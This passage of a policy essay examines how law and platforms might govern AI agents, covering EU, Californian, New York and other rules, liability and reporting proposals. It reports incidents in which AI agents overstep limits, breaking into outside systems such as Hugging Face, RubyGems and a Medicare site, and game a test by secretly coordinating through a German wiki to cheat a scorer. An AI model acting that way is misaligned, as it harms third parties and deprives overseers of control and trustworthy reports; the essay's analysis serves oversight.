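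Hobbyists can log in with an existing account in a minute, but proving that a home-built agent has certain safeguards may require special hardware or an outside audit, and a user who can edit the software can remove the safeguards afterwards. A platform could let anyone read, require a verified operator before an agent posts, and reserve the stricter checks for agents that handle other people's money or data. Most open-source users would then have little extra work, although people who need anonymity, such as whistleblowers, might still be at a disadvantage.

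The concern about large companies is harder to answer. Chan and colleagues expect big platforms to drive adoption of identity checks, perhaps through logins that many other sites already accept, such as Google's. The related IETF draft would let services accept credentials from a list of approved issuers, and small issuers might struggle to get on that list. Companies also have commercial reasons to turn agents away. Flanagan points out that an agent can compare prices and buy something without its user seeing an advertisement.

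Open standards help because they allow many issuers, but each service still decides which ones to trust. Meta owns both Moltbook and the Muse agent, so it could favour its own product and cite safety as the reason. Independent issuers and a right to appeal against suspension would reduce that power. A platform could also let an outside body review any pause lasting more than a day.

### Channels that nobody runs for agents

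None of these measures would have applied automatically to the software server where OpenAI's agents met in July, or to the German wiki that others used. Agents that improvise a channel have no platform owner to check their identities or suspend their accounts. If official platforms become too restrictive, some operators may move their agents elsewhere.

Controls on the agent itself still work in such places. Whatever channel its agents had found, OpenAI could have limited which servers they could write to, kept records outside their reach and cancelled their access. These controls depend on the operator being willing and able to use them, so they offer little protection against people who deliberately run harmful agents.

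Owners of ordinary websites can also set limits without knowing whether a visitor is an agent. On the little-used German wiki, a limit of 50 edits a day for the whole site would have inconvenienced almost nobody and held the agents to at most 350 edits in the week they made about 13,000. They might then have spread their messages across more of the other sites they had found.

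## What law requires of agent operators, and what has been proposed

Most of the controls a platform could build in are optional. Laws on advanced AI put the heaviest duties on the companies that make the most powerful models. People who run agents are subject mainly to older laws on hacking, data protection and negligence, and none of the AI laws below treats agent platforms as a separate category.

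| Rule | On whom it falls | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most powerful models | Model makers | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Makers of the systems and organisations that use them | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Large model makers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
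| New York's RAISE Act | Large model makers | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| China's restrictions on OpenClaw | State agencies, state-owned companies and banks | Introduced in March 2026 |
| Singapore's framework and US agent standards | Anyone who chooses to follow them | Voluntary |

### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act sets extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to do serious harm across the EU market. Their makers must test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

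Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, lists what counts as a serious incident: a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The company must report any such incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

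Article 55 sets the deadline only as "without undue delay", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, attributes to the article limits of 15 days, and two days for the most severe incidents, but these come from a code of practice that companies can sign to help show that they comply. OpenAI has signed it in full. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

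The deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so the 11 days in July when OpenAI failed to notice what its agents were doing would not have counted. A company with poor monitoring therefore has more time to report after an incident occurs than one with good monitoring.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). False or incomplete answers to a request for information can also lead to a fine. Before issuing an order, the Commission normally discusses the problem with the company, which can offer commitments that then become binding.

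These duties do not apply to a business that builds a product on someone else's model, or to a hobbyist running OpenClaw. The Act's rules on human oversight for organisations that use AI cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, credit or critical infrastructure. An amendment in July postponed these rules. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. An agent that books flights or posts on Moltbook would not normally be high-risk, and the Act's duties for users exempt people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

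The July amendment also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that companies build on their own models, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For products such as OpenAI's Dots, one regulator could then examine both the model and the agent.

### Does the Act cover a laboratory test?

The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide for privacy professionals, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research or prototyping. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, so OpenAI has a good argument that the Act did not cover them.

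But the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Article 55 also requires companies to reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development". Recital 115, which explains the article but isn't binding by itself, refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use". If the exemption covered everything inside a laboratory, those words would have very little effect. A company could answer that "development" refers to further work on a model it already sells.

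The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, a phrase the Act uses for planned trials outside a laboratory. OpenAI had planned a closed test, so this exclusion may not apply even though the agents reached real servers.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In its first requests to makers of advanced models, the Office asked, among other things, whether they run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

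The Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officially, it is still assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Unless that argument succeeds and the Act applies to laboratory tests, companies will have a reason to do their riskiest work on models they have not released.

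### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

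The law therefore applies inside the laboratory, but only to extreme dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. It is also a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

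The agents in July tried to deceive a scorer in a test that was not designed to make them do so, but a lawyer could dispute whether this made a catastrophe materially more likely. The German wiki case fits the definition less well. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that US transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events".

New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Its final version largely follows California's law, so it will probably leave the same gap.

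### Restrictions on users, and voluntary guidance

Unlike the American laws, which apply to model developers, China's March restrictions on OpenClaw apply to the organisations that would run the agent. They directly protect sensitive systems, since an agent that a bank never installs cannot leak the bank's records, but they don't protect the bank from agents that other people run.

Singapore's government published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access before they deploy it, make particular people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and teach users what it can do. The framework is voluntary, but an organisation remains legally responsible for what its agents do.

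In February 2026, the US agency NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative covering security, identity and ways for different companies' agents to work together. NIST cannot fine an operator for ignoring a voluntary standard, but customers can require one in their contracts, and a court may consider a failure to follow one when deciding whether an operator was careless.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the wiki

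The German wiki episode is a useful test of disclosure because the agents' behaviour was alarming but the damage was small. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly when the company found out. Researchers at Nightingale saw activity on the wiki stop abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests that some OpenAI staff knew by the summer. Seetharaman and Satter reported on 4 September that officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face.

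Four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look more closely at the wider pattern of agent activity, but that colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and would not have belonged in a report on it.

OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September. It had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, because the attack involved another company's systems, and the wiki as an example of misalignment similar to others it had published. The Next Web calls this distinction "a real one" and notes that the wiki episode does not fit neatly into the EU code's categories, since a few hours of cleanup is not serious harm to property.

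The claim that the two events were unrelated is weaker. The tests may have been different, but in both cases agents that were supposed to work separately found a place to leave messages and used it to help one another cheat. Anyone judging whether the July attack was a freak accident needed to know that something similar had happened in May and June. After the July attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of other such cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer.

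OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about the wiki. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed this on 7 September. He would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it before or after the story became public. Under the EU's system, incident reports go to the authorities, not the public, and the wiki's operator has no right to see them.

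On 16 September OpenAI published the framework it had promised, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case and, if overruled, appeal to senior leaders. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve third parties will generally take longer.

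The wiki belonged to a third party, so a repeat of the episode would probably go on the slower track. The framework is better than no process, and OpenAI has used it to publish cases that nobody else had found. But Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, points out that it is voluntary, so OpenAI can still keep cases to itself. Outsiders were also the first to publish another incident, when researchers described on 11 September an attack that OpenAI's agents had made in May on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages.

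### Australia after the Medicare breach

OpenAI took weeks to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. By November the government was planning tougher AI rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

Existing Australian law was poorly suited to the incident. The national data-breach scheme puts the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the information, not on the intruder, and covers only personal information, which the government believed the agent had not accessed. The basic offence of unauthorised access requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, but the person who set the research task may have known nothing about the break-in. A rule requiring the developer to tell the owner of an affected system within, say, three days would have been simpler to apply than either.

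### When one person's agent acts on another's message

Liability is harder to settle when two people's agents are involved in causing the harm. Suppose Ana's agent posts a command on Moltbook and recommends it for freeing disk space. Ben's agent reads the post and runs the command on his firm's server, where it deletes photographs belonging to Carla, a customer.

Carla's best claim is against Ben's firm, which agreed to store her photographs and gave an agent the power to delete them. The firm probably could not avoid liability by blaming the agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

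Whether Ben can recover the money from Ana depends largely on what she intended. If she told her agent to post a destructive command so that other agents would run it, she has probably committed a crime. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to knowingly transmit a command and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, and using Ben's agent to do it would not excuse her.

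The law gives no clear answer if Ana told her agent only to be helpful. Ben would have to show that she owed a duty of care to strangers whose agents might read the post, that she was careless, and that her carelessness caused the loss. She could reply that people post bad advice on forums every day and that Ben chose to let an agent follow it unsupervised. A court might divide the blame. If it found Ana 30% responsible for a $10,000 loss, she would owe $3,000. But Ben would first have to find her, and a Moltbook account may lead only to an empty Twitter profile.

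Ben might also sue the company that made his agent's model, because the model treated a stranger's post as an instruction. He could not use the US computer-fraud law to sue over negligently designed software, so he would need to rely on his contract or ordinary product law. In the EU, a new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. It does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes, so Carla might have a claim for family photographs, but Ben's firm would not have one for its accounts. The directive also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not cover OpenClaw.

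Moltbook has its own defences. American law generally protects a website from liability for content that others provide, and EU law protects a host from liability for illegal material if it removes the material promptly after learning of it. Those rules assume that a person or company provided the content. Courts would probably treat Ana as the provider of her agent's posts, even though she never saw them. Moltbook's defence would be weaker for the instructions it sends to every agent, because it wrote them.

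The law is clearer about agreements between agents than about harmful advice. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If Ana's agent persuades Ben's to buy something useless, Ben is bound by default and has to argue fraud or mistake to get out of the contract.

Coordinated disorder is the hardest case. In the bank run caused by ten thousand agents, no operator did anything unlawful, and the bank would still have failed if any one of them had not transferred money. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, and here it would have, whichever operator was sued. In a 1980 case about a harmful drug, California's supreme court allowed claims against manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because the victims could not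 tell who had made the pills they were exposed to. But those manufacturers had all sold a harmful product, while the operators in the bank run had only moved their own savings.

Any of these claims needs evidence of what each agent read and did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers and the organisations that deploy agents keep this information and give it to investigators on request. One of its examples is an agent with remote access to a user's machine that changed the system until the computer no longer worked. An investigator could probably reconstruct that sequence, since it involved one owner and one machine. Ben's case also needs Ana's records, which she may have deleted before anyone asked for them.

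### Should companies have to report?

Outsiders uncovered the wiki and RubyGems incidents. OpenAI reported to the EU but apparently declined to answer members of Congress. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, asked whether this proved the need for mandatory rules. If every developer had to report, a careful company would no longer look worse than a secretive one, and investigators could compare incidents across companies.

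The main objection is that a legislator has to choose a threshold for reporting. If it depends on harm, it will miss cases like the wiki. If it covers every unauthorised action, a company that does 20 million test runs a year, with such an action in one of every 10,000, would file 2,000 reports, or about eight every working day, and regulators might miss the important ones. Publishing details too early could also tell attackers about unfixed flaws.

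A workable rule could require a company to report any case in which an agent wrote to, broke into or used an outside system without permission, whatever the damage, and to keep a summary of other incidents for inspection. The company would have to report cases like the wiki, RubyGems, Medicare and Hugging Face ones, but not an agent that cheated inside its own sandbox.

Reports alone would not make investigations independent. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, told Nolan that the terms OpenAI set for the outside inquiry into the July attack made real independence impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups such as METR rely on the goodwill of the companies they investigate. An accident investigator with legal powers could demand records and set the scope of its own inquiry.

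### Licences for large deployments

Licensing could prevent some harm instead of documenting it afterwards. A company that wanted to run more than, say, 1,000 agents at once would first have to show a regulator that it could monitor them, stop them and keep records. US regulators set a precedent in finance after the flash crash of 2010, when they required brokers that give traders direct access to the market to put automatic limits on the traders' orders.

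An inspector who visited OpenAI before July might have asked why supposedly separate agents shared a server. But the inspector might equally have let the test continue, as OpenAI's own staff did after looking into an alert in June. Licences also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand delays. And they can miss large networks made up of small operators. Nearly everyone who owned agents on Moltbook would presumably have stayed below the threshold, although the site had more than a million registered agents.

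A regulator could also license the platform, whose owner can count accounts and pause channels. The regulator would then have only one company to inspect. Agents that met by email or on a neglected wiki would still need no licence.

### Outlawing large swarms

Davenport argues that large swarms should be illegal because people cannot keep track of them. Police can at least confront a flash mob of teenagers, he writes, but "there are no police for AI flash mobs". Under a ban, nobody would have to predict which swarm will go wrong. It would also stop companies from running systems before working out how to supervise them.

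A strict limit would have serious drawbacks. It would have ruled out the 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem and Anthropic's group of 45 that searched for security flaws. Criminals would probably ignore a ban, which would leave defenders with fewer agents than attackers. Davenport himself cites an Anthropic report on hackers who use swarms to investigate targets and build malware. A ban would also have to cover agents launched to work alone, like those in July.

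*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, 2025) proposes a limit on agents' autonomy instead of their number. It argues that the more control a person gives up to an agent, the greater the risk to people. This limit would cover the single agent that broke into the Medicare site, which a ban on swarms would not. It is also easier to apply to a small operator, who can be asked whether a person approves payments and deletions. But full autonomy is a matter of degree, and people chose when to end the tests in which agents escaped.

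A ban limited to the most dangerous combination might be more practical. It could apply to large groups of agents with open internet access and no tested way to stop them. The Navier–Stokes work would remain legal because its agents used a stored copy of the web.

### Relying on existing law

Existing law applies to everyone, and courts can use it without defining "agent". Hugging Face reported the July attack to the police as it would any other attack. California's attorney general is reportedly investigating, and 15 states have demanded that the evidence be preserved. The prospect of damages gives companies a reason to find safeguards that legislators have not thought of.

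Computer-crime laws, however, mostly depend on what a person knew or intended. Many of the agents in July wrote that their actions were unauthorised, but an agent's knowledge is not legally a person's. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if staff knew that agents were breaking in and let them carry on. Civil claims are also weak, because the wiki's operator lost only a few hours of work. That is hardly worth a lawsuit against one of the world's largest AI companies, so the company would pay almost nothing, however worrying the behaviour was.

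### Laboratories and public platforms

Proposals written for public websites would do little about secret tests. To counter political manipulation, Schroeder and colleagues call for platforms to run swarm-detection dashboards and undergo transparency audits, and for a UN-backed observatory. These measures could help on Moltbook or a social network, but they would not have revealed the messages on OpenAI's internal server.

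| Proposal | Internal laboratory tests | Public agent platforms | Agents on private computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Yes, if it covers unreleased models | Only if platforms must report too | Barely |
| Licences for large deployments | Yes, if it counts agents under test | Yes, through the platform's owner | No, most operators are too small |
| Ban on large swarms | Only if it covers agents meant to work alone | Yes | In theory, but hard to enforce |
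| Existing law | Once someone outside suffers harm | Once someone suffers harm | Only if the victim can find the operator |
| Swarm detection and audits on platforms | No | Yes | Only while the agents use a platform |

Reporting is the easiest of these measures to extend to laboratories, because the companies already keep the records and the EU already has an office to receive reports. Legislators would mainly have to make clear that the reporting rules cover unreleased models, and let the owners of affected websites see the reports that concern them. All of these measures are harder to apply to agents on private computers, because a hobbyist in another country may not know that an agent has done anything, and the person it harmed may not know whom to ask.
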